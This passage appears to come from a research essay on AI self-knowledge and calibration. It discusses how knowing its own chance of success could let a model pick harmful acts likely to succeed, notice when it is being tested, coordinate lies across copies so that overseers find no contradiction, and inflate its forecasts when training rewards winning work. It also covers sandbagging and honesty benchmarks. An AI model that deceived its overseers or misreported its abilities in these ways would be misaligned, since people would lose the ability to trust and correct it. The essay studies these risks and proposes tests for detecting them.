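Before the correction, both agents accept every job, complete 40 and fail 60. After it, the first agent declines everything, which avoids the loss but earns nothing. The second accepts the 50 jobs with a 60% chance of success, completes 30 and fails 20. If the jobs were harmful acts and each failure risked discovery, the correction would make both agents more cautious, but only the second could select the acts more likely to succeed.

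Discrimination matters less if nearly all the jobs are easy or nearly all are hard. If the corrected chances were 90% and 70%, the second agent should accept every job, just as it would if it couldn't tell the jobs apart. Barkan and colleagues similarly calculated that current models did significantly better than chance only on jobs of intermediate difficulty.

Overconfidence may not limit these risks for long. A user with a record of the model's results could correct for it, and some models can partly correct for it themselves after seeing their own failures. Future models may also learn from published research in their training data that language models are overconfident.

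### Knowing about itself and its situation

Binder and colleagues worry that introspection could increase a model's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. They suggest that a model could use what it does and doesn't know to infer how its developers evaluate it. For example, a model that knew a lot about AI research but nothing about tests for deception might suspect that its developers had removed that information on purpose.

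Binder and colleagues also suggest that copies of a model could coordinate without communicating. If each copy could predict what the others would say, they could all tell the same lie, and an overseer who compared their answers would find no contradiction. But the training in their study didn't reliably improve this kind of coordination.

In the discussion below their post, a sceptic suggested that the training had only taught models to ignore the hypothetical wording. A model asked for the third letter of the answer it would give might just answer the original question and pick out the third letter. Someone replied that a model could still learn something about itself this way, such as whether it tends to choose the option that brings more wealth. This ability could also help copies of a model coordinate, because a model that can work out its own answer can often predict a copy's answer,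 whether or not we call this introspection.

### Would an accurate model also be honest?

A model could know its chance of success and misreport it. The Brier reward favours honest forecasts only if the forecast has no other effect on what the model earns. Suppose training also rewards a model for winning work, and a higher forecast wins more of it. Let *p* be the true chance of success, *c* the stated chance and *bc* the extra reward, where *b* sets its size. The expected reward is then

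1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² + bc

which is highest when c = p + b/2, as long as this is no more than 1. If *b* is 0.4, a model with a 30% chance of success does best by claiming 50%. To exaggerate by the right amount, it needs to know its true chance, so the training would reward both better self-knowledge and misreporting. An extra reward for appearing less capable would push forecasts down instead. This is separate from the incentive to fail on purpose, because here the model misstates its chance without changing its attempt.

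Even a reward without this flaw doesn't guarantee honest forecasts after training, when nobody may be checking them. A model could give accurate forecasts in tests and still give false ones when that would benefit it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures accuracy and honesty separately, suggests that more accurate models aren't necessarily more honest. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Simple methods, such as adjusting a model's internal representations, improved honesty. The benchmark measures honesty in general, so its results don't show how often models would lie about their own chances of success.

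Barkan and colleagues take the close match between models' forecasts and decisions as evidence that models report their confidence reliably, though in an earlier post they were less sure that these reports were faithful. But models in the contracts experiment had nothing to gain by misstating their confidence, so the match doesn't show what they would do if misstating it helped them.

Researchers could test this by asking a model to forecast its results on the same tasks under two conditions, one neutral and one in which a high or low forecast would benefit the model. They could compare both sets of forecasts with its actual results. If the neutral forecasts were accurate and the others were wrong in the direction that benefited the model, it would probably be misreporting. The test would be harder to interpret if the model forecast badly in both conditions, because its errors could be honest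 mistakes. Better self-knowledge could therefore make dishonesty easier to detect.

Developers could also train models directly to be honest. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tunes models on 770 short conversations to teach them to reveal hidden objectives. In each conversation, the assistant answers a school-level question correctly or incorrectly, and the user asks whether the answer was true. The assistant always replies truthfully. A model can learn to do this by checking the fact, as any other model could, and it loses nothing by admitting an error. Revealing a hidden objective is a much harder test, because the model may be unable to achieve the objective once people know about it.

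Alternatively, the separate predictor described earlier could stop an agent that is likely to fail, without teaching the agent its own limits. It might also have less incentive than the agent to misreport the agent's abilities. But misuse would still be possible, since an attacker with a record of the agent's results could build a similar predictor and use it to choose which attacks to attempt.
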